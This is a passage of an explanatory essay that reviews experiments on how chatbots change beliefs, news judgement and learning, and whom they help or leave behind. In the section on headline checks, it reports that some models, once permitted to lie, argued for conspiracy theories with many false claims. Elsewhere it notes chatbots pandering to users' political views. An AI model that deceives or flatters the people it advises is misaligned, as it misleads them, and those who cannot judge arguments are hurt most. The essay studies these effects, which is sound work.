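If people could tell good arguments from bad ones, an AI should persuade them of true claims more easily than false ones. Costello and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in the average change in belief. GPT-4o moved people's beliefs about 12 points toward whichever side it argued for.

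Suppose an assistant always moves people 12 points towards the side it takes, and takes the right side on a share *q* of questions. The average movement towards the truth is then

12*q* − 12(1 − *q*) = 12(2*q* − 1) points

An assistant that is right on 95% of questions moves people 10.8 points towards the truth on average. One that is right half the time does no good overall, and one that is right on 10% moves people 9.6 points away from the truth. People who cannot judge the arguments depend entirely on the assistant's accuracy, much like the participants who answered questions about films with an AI that was nearly always wrong.

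The averages don't show that large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. False arguments tended to persuade many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while true arguments led a smaller number to abandon it.

The AI also changed what people said they would post publicly more when it argued against a false theory than when it argued for one. In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would probably post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After the AI argued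 for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by at most 8.8 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, an AI could mislead many individuals without the falsehood spreading far beyond them. However, the posts were hypothetical, and people do share false claims in real life.

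True claims have the clearest advantage over false ones when the AI has to be accurate, because accurate evidence is easier to find for a true claim than for a false one. That advantage comes from decisions made by the company that builds the model, which other people can try to undo.

People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, so they had the most to gain from an honest AI and were most at risk from a dishonest one. Frequent users and more educated people moved less. In the experiment on 30 everyday decisions, however, frequent users' choices converged more after a chat. Experience may make people more willing to use an assistant's advice but warier of an assistant that is plainly trying to persuade them.

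These results don't show how often a dishonest AI would mislead informed users, because the participants had no firm view. Costello and colleagues leave for later studies the question of whether an AI could create doubt in people who were sure that a theory was false. A dishonest AI would widen the gap between those people and everyone else if they resisted it, but would make everyone less accurate if they were persuaded as easily as uncertain people.

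### Looking things up with a chatbot or a search engine

People in the conspiracy experiments could not avoid hearing one side argued at length, but someone who looks up a political question can word it in a slanted way or stop reading early. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this more ordinary use in trials with 2,858 people in the UK, reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*.

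Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four subjects and rated the statements again. In the first trial, with 1,147 people, some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others used a search engine. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, and the two groups' ratings changed by nearly the same amount. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, and search users took 19.8.

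The two tools may not be equally effective. Doing research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 on the researchers' statistical scale. The estimated difference between the tools was only 0.02, but its 95% range ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so the difference could be as large as half the improvement.

The second trial, with 1,711 people, compared an ordinary GPT-4o with one told to support the user's existing views and one told to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on beliefs about the true and false statements or on political opinions. This result conflicts with experiments in which agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. One possible reason is that these participants had factual research to do and could ask the chatbot their own questions, which gave the chatbot less opportunity for sustained one-sided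 argument.

Luettgau and colleagues report how beliefs changed on average, but not how they changed among people who started out wrong. Suppose half the participants are unsure about a false statement and rate it 4 out of 7, while the other half believe it and rate it 6. If everyone's rating falls by half a point, the gap between the two halves stays at two points. If the unsure half drops by a full point and the believers don't move, the average fall is the same but the gap grows to three points. A chatbot could therefore match a search engine on average but help misinformed users either less or more than the search engine does.

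In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) gave 194 people a debatable statement, such as "Students should have to wear school uniforms", and either a chatbot running gpt-5-mini or a search engine to research it. Participants listed arguments for and against the statement before and after their research, then explained their own position.

| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
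| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Quality of reasoning (out of 4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Did not change their attitude | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Time spent on research | 8.0 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

Neither of the first two differences was statistically significant. With both tools, people who started with strong attitudes listed fewer new arguments and reasoned less well than people with weak ones. This fits the finding that people who care most about their theory are the hardest to persuade. But a firm opinion on school uniforms is not a false belief, so the study provides little evidence about misinformed users.

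Surprisingly, chatbot users with the least intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong, listed more new arguments and reasoned better than those with the most. Among search users, humility made no difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and their tests found no significant evidence that humility changed how the two tools compared, so the pattern could easily be chance. Most participants lived in South Africa and had a university degree, so a different group might give different results.

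The choice between search engines and chatbots is becoming less clear because many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, and many chatbots search the web before they answer.

### When an AI checks the headlines

An AI can also give a verdict on a claim the user has just seen. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing people political headlines with fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly labelled 90% of the false headlines but often gave uncertain verdicts on the true ones. Its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's discernment between true and false headlines, whereas fact-checks by humans did.

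The AI's mistakes cancelled out much of its help. When it labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a false one, they believed it more. The second reaction was reasonable on average, because the AI recognised nine-tenths of the false headlines, so a headline it was unsure about was more likely than usual to be true. But people who reacted this way were misled on the few false headlines the AI had missed.

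That model is several generations old, and the experiment is now most useful as a warning about how people react to a hesitant or mistaken verdict. Newer models can be much more accurate. In the conspiracy experiment, only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, even in conversations where it was allowed to lie. But when Claude Opus 4.6 was allowed to lie, 40.7% of its claims in support of the theories were false, and the figures for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were above 80%. These figures measure what the models would do on request, not how accurately they check headlines for an ordinary user.

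### Whether chatbots pull whole publics towards experts

If chatbots give millions of people similar and mostly accurate answers, they might change public opinion as a whole. The philosopher Dan Williams made this case in March 2026 in an essay called *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. "LLMs are a technocratising force," Williams writes in a passage that Roper quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026). LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The argument runs roughly like this:

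1. Social media gave a large audience to people outside the elite, including those whose views experts reject, such as conspiracy theorists and promoters of quack medicine.
2. Companies build chatbots to give accurate and balanced answers, and these tend to follow expert opinion.
3. As people get more of their information from chatbots, they hear more of what experts think.
4. They believe enough of it to move closer to the experts, and so to each other.

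Williams compares chatbots to the expert bureaus proposed by the journalist Walter Lippmann. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised Williams's essay, Lippmann argued a century ago that the modern world was too large for citizens to understand at first hand, and that these bureaus should gather the facts and explain them. Williams thinks technology companies have built something similar in pursuit of profit. Williams also draws on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who Hvylya says calls chatbots an "epistemically converging" technology because they bring people's pictures of reality closer together.

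The second premise has reasonable support, at least for well-known falsehoods. The third is less certain. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 UK election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. That is a lot for a new technology, but 54% of those surveyed had got political information from television. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts, contrary to Williams, that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people will go on consuming little political news. In the field experiment, fewer than half of users had even one relevant conversation in eight weeks, which is consistent with that prediction.

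The effect also depends on what chatbots replace. If people use them instead of a search engine, the UK trials suggest little will change. If they replace an hour of political videos chosen by a social media platform, the effect could be much larger, but nobody has tested that directly.

In the experiment on everyday decisions, an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, which gives the fourth premise some support. Delusional spirals show that the premise can fail badly for individuals. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) cites reports of "AI psychosis" as evidence against the whole idea, but such cases could be disastrous for the people concerned and still be too rare to shift public opinion.

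### The *Financial Times* analysis

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey answers on policy and society to represent people with different views, and tested how chatbots would respond to them. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four drew hardliners on both sides towards more moderate positions. They also almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism. People who post on social media are more likely than the general public to believe these claims.

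James Rosen-Birch, a technologist and writer, attacked Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). Other AI models played the users in the analysis. Burn-Murdoch estimated how a user's opinion would change by averaging the user's original position, weighted at 80%, with the chatbot's reply, weighted at 20%. Rosen-Birch points out that the study cited for this weighting tested chatbots built to persuade, and did not show that people move a fifth of the way towards any view a chatbot expresses.

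The weighting matters more than its size suggests because it makes convergence almost inevitable. Suppose two users are at −8 and +8 on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

| How the chatbot replies | Replies to the two users | Users' new positions | Gap (from 16 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same to everyone | −1 and −1 | −6.6 and +6.2 | 12.8 points |
| Leans heavily towards the user | −5 and +5 | −7.4 and +7.4 | 14.8 points |
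| More extreme than the user | −10 and +10 | −8.4 and +8.4 | 16.8 points |

A flattering chatbot still narrows the gap in the second row. By this formula, two opponents can move apart only if the chatbot's replies to them are further apart than their own views. Real people don't always follow the formula. In the models of sycophancy, someone who hears a milder version of their own view can take it as confirmation and become surer of it.

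Rosen-Birch also unfairly accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch ran the test with chatbots that knew the user's politics, and found that they still drew hardliners towards the centre on average. The audit that found chatbots pandering to simulated users need not contradict this, since a chatbot can shift towards a hardliner's views and still be more moderate than the hardliner. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is useful evidence of the positions chatbots take, but it only weakly shows how far they move real people.

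### Agreement with experts and accuracy

Moving towards the political centre does not necessarily improve accuracy. Some questions, such as how high taxes should be, have no correct answer, and the moderate answer to a factual question can be wrong. The chatbots' refusal to endorse claims linking vaccines to autism matters much more for the gap between informed and misinformed users than their politics does.

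Agreement with experts is a better sign of accuracy, but experts can be wrong too. Doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium was a major cause. A chatbot that followed expert opinion in 1980 would have told the few people who suspected an infection that they were wrong, and a study that scored answers against expert opinion would have counted this as a success.

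Suppose experts are right about 95 of 100 questions, and a chatbot persuades everyone to agree with the experts. Most people would become better informed, and the accuracy gap would disappear. But everyone would be wrong about the same five questions, and no one who disagreed would be left to find the mistakes.

Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, argues that AI will weaken the authority of individual experts. Page and Williams could both be right, even though their predictions sound opposed, because "experts" can mean one prominent authority or the balance of evidence across a field. Page's example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who confidently promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and dismissed critics by appealing to his own credentials. Large trials later found that the drug did not help hospital patients. A chatbot that summarised those trials would have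 moved people away from Raoult and towards the expert consensus.

There is some evidence that chatbots do not reject everything that sounds like a conspiracy. In the 2024 experiments, 1.2% of participants named a theory that was true, such as the CIA's secret mind-control programme, MK Ultra. The AI had the same instruction to argue against these theories, but participants' belief in them did not fall significantly. With so few people, the estimate is very uncertain. A better test would use questions on which experts have changed their minds and check whether models trained before the change could be persuaded by the evidence that persuaded the experts.

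## What users still know once the assistant is gone

A chatbot can correct someone's false belief without making them better at spotting the next falsehood. Suppose someone thinks a photograph shows a recent bombing, and a chatbot tells them it comes from an older war. They may remember that for months, just as people in the conspiracy experiments remained less convinced of their theory two months later. But unless they have also learned to trace a photograph to its source, they could fall for another one just as easily.

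A gap between users can therefore narrow while they have an assistant and widen again when they lose it. For example, the two groups that start at 80% and 40% rise to 85% and 65% with an AI's help, which narrows the gap from 40 points to 20. If neither group learns anything, the gap returns to 40 points once the AI is gone. If both keep the same share of their improvement, some of the narrowing lasts. The weaker group improved five times as much, so the gap can grow beyond 40 points only if that group keeps less than a fifth of the share that the stronger group keeps, assuming nobody ends up worse than before. In the Argentine business experiment, part of the education gap reappeared within minutes of participants losing the assistant.

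### Judging news over a month

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people learn to recognise fake news by discussing it with a chatbot. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people in the United States and Britain judged headlines with pictures, half of them real and half AI-generated fakes. Each session had three steps:

1. Participants judged four items alone.
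2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot running GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer, and then judged them again.
3. They judged four new items alone.

Accuracy on the same items rose by an average of 21 percentage points between steps 1 and 2. The study's other main figure, a fall of 15.3 points, compares step 3 in the first session with step 3 in the last, so it does not measure how much of the 21-point gain people lost.

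The large gain during use is unsurprising because the researchers had removed the items their system misjudged. The benefit rate was about 81% and the harm rate was 1.3%. But participants may have learned little about how to check a story themselves. One said the chatbot had looked up the sources, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

The fall came almost entirely from fake items, which participants increasingly mistook for real ones. However, step 3 came right after a long conversation with the chatbot, when people may have been tired or less alert. Step 1 is a better test of lasting skill, since participants had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Step 1 accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.127). The study therefore provides stronger evidence that people failed to learn than that they lost a skill.

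Even the 15.3-point fall amounts to only about 0.6 of an item per person, because each person judged so few items. The researchers recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. No group did the same task without AI, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could explain some of the decline. Rani and colleagues did not compare people who had been good at spotting fakes with those who had been bad at it.

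### A larger test in three countries

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with misleading captions. Some participants received links to sources, some received a written explanation, and some talked with a chatbot. A control group saw unrelated news. The chatbot asked about the picture, the caption and the source in five steps before giving a verdict, so users had a chance to learn how to check a claim.

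The researchers measured discernment on a five-point scale immediately and again a week later, when participants had no help. The first two columns below are in standard deviations. The last column shows the change in discernment over the week, in scale points, minus the change in the control group.

| | Discernment at once | Willingness to share false claims | Change in discernment over the week |
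|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Chatbot | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.10 (p = 0.090) |

Only the chatbot significantly improved discernment at first, by about 0.07 points on the five-point scale. The figures fit better with this small gain disappearing than with the reversal that Jaidka and colleagues infer. A loss of 0.10 points would leave chatbot users only about 0.03 points below the control group, which is too small a difference to tell from zero.

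The results also do not rule out that the chatbot group kept its whole advantage over the week, because the estimated loss is not significantly different from zero. Statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists, was only 24–41% for the main follow-up comparisons within each country and 49% for all three countries together, while researchers usually aim for 80%. Jaidka and colleagues calculated these power figures from the observed effects, so the figures add little to the p-values.

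Some evidence for a real decline comes from India, where discernment in the chatbot group fell by 0.38 standard deviations on one measure. The decline was about as large for claims people had not seen before as for repeated ones. In Singapore, it appeared mainly for repeated claims, and in the United States there was no consistent effect. The countries did not differ significantly in a formal test, so these patterns may be partly noise. The researchers did not report whether people who initially believed the false captions kept more of the benefit than others, or less.

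The effects of corrections made without AI can also fade. According to Jaidka and colleagues, fact-checks in one four-country study still had an effect after two weeks, but the effects of COVID-19 corrections in another study wore off within weeks. An hour of media-literacy training with a teacher in India produced no measurable improvement, so it seems unlikely that a few minutes with a chatbot would reliably teach the same skill.

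### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

Schools offer a stronger test because students practise a skill and then take an exam on it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students solved practice problems and then took an exam on similar problems without help.

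During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a guarded tutor. The tutor used the same model but was given the correct solutions and told to give hints instead of answers. Each chatbot's score in the table is the average score with books and notes plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
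|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with books and notes, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but had almost no effect on exam scores.

The ordinary chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it repeatedly. Its mistakes could have taught students the wrong method, but when it made more logical errors on a practice problem, students did not do significantly worse on the matching exam problem. The researchers think students learned less mainly because they asked for solutions instead of working them out. Those students did not believe they had learned less, and students with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

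An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports that both chatbots made practice scores less unequal, but neither significantly changed inequality in exam scores. In planned tests, the researchers found little or no evidence that some kinds of students gained or lost more than others.

The narrowing during practice may be smaller than it sounds. The researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each student's share of the total score. For two students with 20 and 40 points, the index is 0.56. If both gain 30 points, it falls to 0.51, even though they are still 20 points apart. Practice scores rose a lot, so the index could have fallen even if weaker students gained no more points than stronger ones.

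### A gain that lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a study at Middlebury College in the United States. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, and half could not. Everyone then took a test without help, and nearly all took another about a week later.

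| | Without AI access | With AI access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after learning | 56.3% | 63.0% | 6.7 points |
| Test about a week later | 49.5% | 54.6% | 5.1 points |

About three-quarters of the advantage remained, and both differences were statistically significant. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used the provided ChatGPT account, so the effect on users was probably larger. Students who had originally had access also wrote clearer essays, more relevant to the question, when they worked without AI a week later.

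Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain at most about a third of the immediate gain.

Students with AI access worked for about as long as those without it, but spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The researchers used chat logs to separate students who asked for explanations from those who had the AI do the work. A week later, students who had asked for explanations outscored those without access by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for students who had the AI do the work. Neither figure was significant at the usual threshold. The two groups differed more clearly in their essays. Students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays with it, but had no advantage when they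 wrote without it. However, students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Other studies have found lasting gains. Contractor and Reyes cite one that found a gain of 0.41 standard deviations in writing cover letters when people were tested 24 hours later, and another that found the same gain in modifying computer code after a week. They also combined 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning, and found a positive average effect of 0.18. Gains often came from AI that acted as a coach, and losses often came from AI that could do the practice for the learner. However, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no effect on overall learning in two laboratory experiments.

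### When AI saves study time

At Middlebury, students had little to gain by finishing early because they had to stay in the room. Elsewhere, people can use AI to spend less time learning. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to study topics in AI and prepare a short presentation. Half could use ChatGPT, and half were told to avoid AI. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group got 68.5%.

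The ChatGPT group studied for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the difference shrank from 11 points to 6.5. Shorter study time may therefore explain about two-fifths of the effect, although students who chose to study longer may have differed in other ways.

Barcaui argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but nobody tested the students when they finished studying, so that group may instead have learned less. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI. The students had no formal training in AI, and the trial did not compare those who knew more about the subject with those who knew less. Experience with AI tools had only a weak, non-significant association with test scores.

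*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a much larger study, also links saved time to poor learning. It uses school records for 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county to compare how results changed after students began using AI with how they changed among students who never did. Within six months, homework scores rose by 18% and time per assignment fell by 30%, but monthly exam scores fell by 20%. Losses in the entrance exams for high school and college took about two years to reach their full size, which suggests that a one-week experiment could miss most of the harm.

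About 80% of AI users finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks, as if the AI had done it. The losses were concentrated among these users. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students had only small losses.

The estimated loss on the monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations. It would be about half that if measured against the spread of marks in a single subject, but that is still very large for education research. The study was not a randomised trial, and students who were losing interest in school may have turned to AI at the same time, which would make AI look more harmful than it was. The study also relied on students' own reports of when they started using AI.

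Time cannot explain every result, since the Turkish students practised in fixed sessions and still did worse with the ordinary chatbot. This is probably because solving the problems was the main way to learn. At Middlebury, students could let the AI draft part of the essay and still learn the subject by reading about it. An assistant seems to do the most harm when it takes over the part of a task that teaches the skill.

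In *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), people spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google, without Google's AI summaries. ChatGPT users mentioned checking a fact seven times in 98 diary entries, compared with 31 times in 140 for Google users. They also scored lower on the final test, with 11.6 points out of 17 against 12.9, but the difference was not significant, and only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished the study. On a question that asked people to interpret a food label, the ChatGPT group went from 64% correct before the study to 57% afterwards, while the Google group went from 62% to 95%. If the difference is real, comparing sources may itself teach people to judge information.

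### Who keeps the knowledge

Students at Middlebury do not seem to have benefited equally from AI access. It raised test scores by only 0.05 standard deviations among students in the bottom quarter by college grades, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 in the other three quarters. The pattern was similar when students were grouped by their scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test. This suggests AI helped most students but left the weakest further behind. However, each quarter contained only about 50 students, about half with AI access, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

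In China, high-achieving students' exam results fell more than other students' results, though they also had more room to fall. If that estimate is right, AI narrowed the gap in exam results by making everyone do worse.

| Study | Average result without AI | Difference between stronger and weaker students |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Worse | No clear difference |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | No clear change | No clear difference |
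| Contractor and Reyes | Better | Weakest quarter gained least |
| Barcaui | Worse | Not reported by prior knowledge |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Worse | High achievers lost more |

In Barcaui's trial, the reported standard deviation of scores was smaller with ChatGPT (1.5 points on a ten-point scale) than without it (1.7), although the paper describes the ChatGPT group's scores as more spread out. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think that AI made retained knowledge more unequal.

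Other evidence on who benefits is also divided. In an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam, an AI tutor worked best for those who knew less at the start. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, a review of 29 experiments and similar studies, found that students who were good at managing their own learning gained 0.86 standard deviations, while those who were bad at it gained 0.28. The review covered thinking skills, not what students remembered weeks later.

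Both results could be true, because a student can know little about a subject and still study well. In the Chinese data, AI users who still spent a normal amount of time on homework had not been better students beforehand. AI could therefore create a new gap between people who use it to learn and people who use it to avoid learning, with strong and weak students on both sides.

These classroom studies reveal little about misinformed users because most of the Middlebury students, like the participants in Argentina, began uninformed. Participants in the news experiments were often wrong, but usually about a picture they had first seen moments earlier.

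The conspiracy experiments followed people with false beliefs, but they included no informed users for comparison and did not test whether participants became better at judging evidence on their own. A trial could compare the two groups and test their independent judgment by recording what people believe and how sure they are, randomly giving some of them an assistant, and testing everyone weeks later on the same claims and on new ones.

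## Design choices that change who benefits

Besides making an assistant more accurate, developers can change how it presents its answers. They can make it argue both sides, hold back its advice until the user has made a choice, offer a button for checking a claim, or ask questions instead of answering them. Most of these designs aim to lower the harm rate by stopping people from following bad advice. But misinformed users have no right answer to lose on the questions they get wrong, so on those questions a design helps them only if it raises the benefit rate.

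Researchers have rarely checked whether a design affects informed and misinformed users differently. Only one of the design experiments cited here recruited people based on what they already believed. The others grouped people by traits such as how much they enjoy thinking, or reported their main results as averages across all participants.

### Two AIs that argue with each other

A person who cannot check an AI's answer may still be able to judge which of two opposing AIs has the better case. AI safety researchers have proposed debates between AIs for this reason, hoping that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

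*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate on 34 people with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, said how confident they were, discussed it with AI for three rounds, and judged it again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Each format had 448 sessions.

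| | Mainstream, before | Mainstream, after | Sceptical, before | Sceptical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream participants and sceptics by about seven points and left the gap between them at about two. The paper emphasises that debate helped mainstream participants most. They were right 15.2 points more often after a debate than after hearing the single adviser, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. The advantage looks larger for mainstream participants mainly because the single adviser misled them, lowering their accuracy by 7.5 points while raising the sceptics' by five. The difference between the groups could also be chance (p = 0.13).

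The groups differed most in how they reacted when the single adviser wrongly contradicted them.

| What the single adviser did | Mainstream participants who switched | Sceptics who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly contradicted their answer | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrongly contradicted their answer | 60.5% | 39.1% |

Sceptics accepted good corrections almost as often as mainstream participants did, but accepted bad ones much less often. When the adviser endorsed a participant's wrong answer, sceptics abandoned it 27.7% of the time, compared with 9.3% for mainstream participants. People who doubt official accounts of COVID-19 may also doubt a confident AI, which is useful when the AI is wrong half the time.

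The published figures also imply a benefit rate and a harm rate for each group.

| | Benefit rate, mainstream | Benefit rate, sceptical | Harm rate, mainstream | Harm rate, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 43% | 46% | 13% | 17% |
| Single adviser | 42% | 49% | 36% | 25% |

People who heard a debate corrected their wrong answers no more often than people whose adviser was wrong half the time. Debate's whole advantage was that people more often kept answers that were already right. Hearing both sides gives people a reason to keep a right answer that a one-sided argument might have talked them out of, but it also exposes them to the best case for a wrong one.

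This could be a particular problem for people who are sure of a wrong answer. Debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers held with low confidence, 50.0% of those held with moderate confidence, and 33.3% of those held with high confidence. The single adviser corrected 41.9% of the high-confidence errors, but the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). A study would need roughly 500 high-confidence errors per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, and Rahman and colleagues had fewer than 200 errors per format across all confidence levels.

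The two groups also began almost equally accurate, so there was hardly any gap to close. People's general views about COVID-19 are a poor guide to how accurately they judge specific claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The mainstream and sceptical groups therefore do not correspond neatly to informed and misinformed users.

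Ordinary assistants are right much more than half the time, which would change the comparison with debate. If people reacted to each piece of good and bad advice as they did in the experiment, a single adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring mainstream participants to about 80% and sceptics to about 78%, both well above what debate achieved. On the same assumption, the single adviser would match debate at about 74% accuracy for mainstream participants and 63% for sceptics. Debate therefore seems most useful when nobody knows whether a single adviser can be trusted, and less useful for questions that a good model reliably gets right.

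Debate did improve calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing the single adviser. Among mainstream participants who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by an average of 20 points with the single adviser and about ten points with a debate.

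### Making people think first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, slow people down so that they form a view before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

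The researchers compared three forcing designs with simpler designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. In one forcing design, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. The analysis covered 199 people.

| Found the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced to think first |
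|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forced reflection more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than they would have without AI. It did not change overall accuracy, which implies that accuracy fell when the AI was right, from an estimated 72% to 67%.

At these rates, forced reflection would improve average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time. With a more reliable assistant, it would slightly lower average accuracy. It would also tend to hurt people who start out wrong. When an AI is right 90% of the time and people follow half of its contrary advice, it corrects 45% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. If a design makes people equally warier of good and bad advice, and they follow only 40% of it, those figures fall to 36% and 4%,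 so informed users gain one percentage point of accuracy and misinformed users lose nine. A design against overreliance can therefore widen the accuracy gap unless it makes people more selective about which advice they follow.

The researchers worried that designs that demand effort might mostly help people who like making it, creating a different kind of inequality. They therefore split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. The table shows results for questions where the AI was wrong.

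| | Enjoy thinking more, advice at once | Enjoy thinking more, forced | Enjoy thinking less, advice at once | Enjoy thinking less, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

People who enjoy thinking gained nine points on the full task, while the others' three-point gain was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forced reflection might widen the gap between the two groups, but the evidence for this is weak. The published margins of error suggest that the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance, and both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient. Across all questions, the gap on the full task was 19 points when people saw the advice at once and 22 when they had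 to think first.

More surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong suggestion more often than the others did, perhaps because the others made more mistakes of their own. Enjoying thinking evidently doesn't protect people from bad advice that comes with a tidy explanation.

People who enjoy thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while other people rated the two about equally. If users could switch off forced reflection, those who gained most from it might be the first to do so.

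Nobody in this experiment had a long-held false belief about the ingredients of a meal, and forced reflection could work differently for someone who did. A person who commits to a false answer before seeing any advice may defend it more firmly, but may also notice that the AI's answer differs and wonder why. *To Trust or to Think* does not show which reaction is more common.

### Letting the AI decide when it is sure

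In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that the best arrangement was for the AI to decide the cases it was sure about by itself and leave the rest to people, telling them exactly how unsure it was. This is nearly the opposite of having an assistant give advice only when it is confident.

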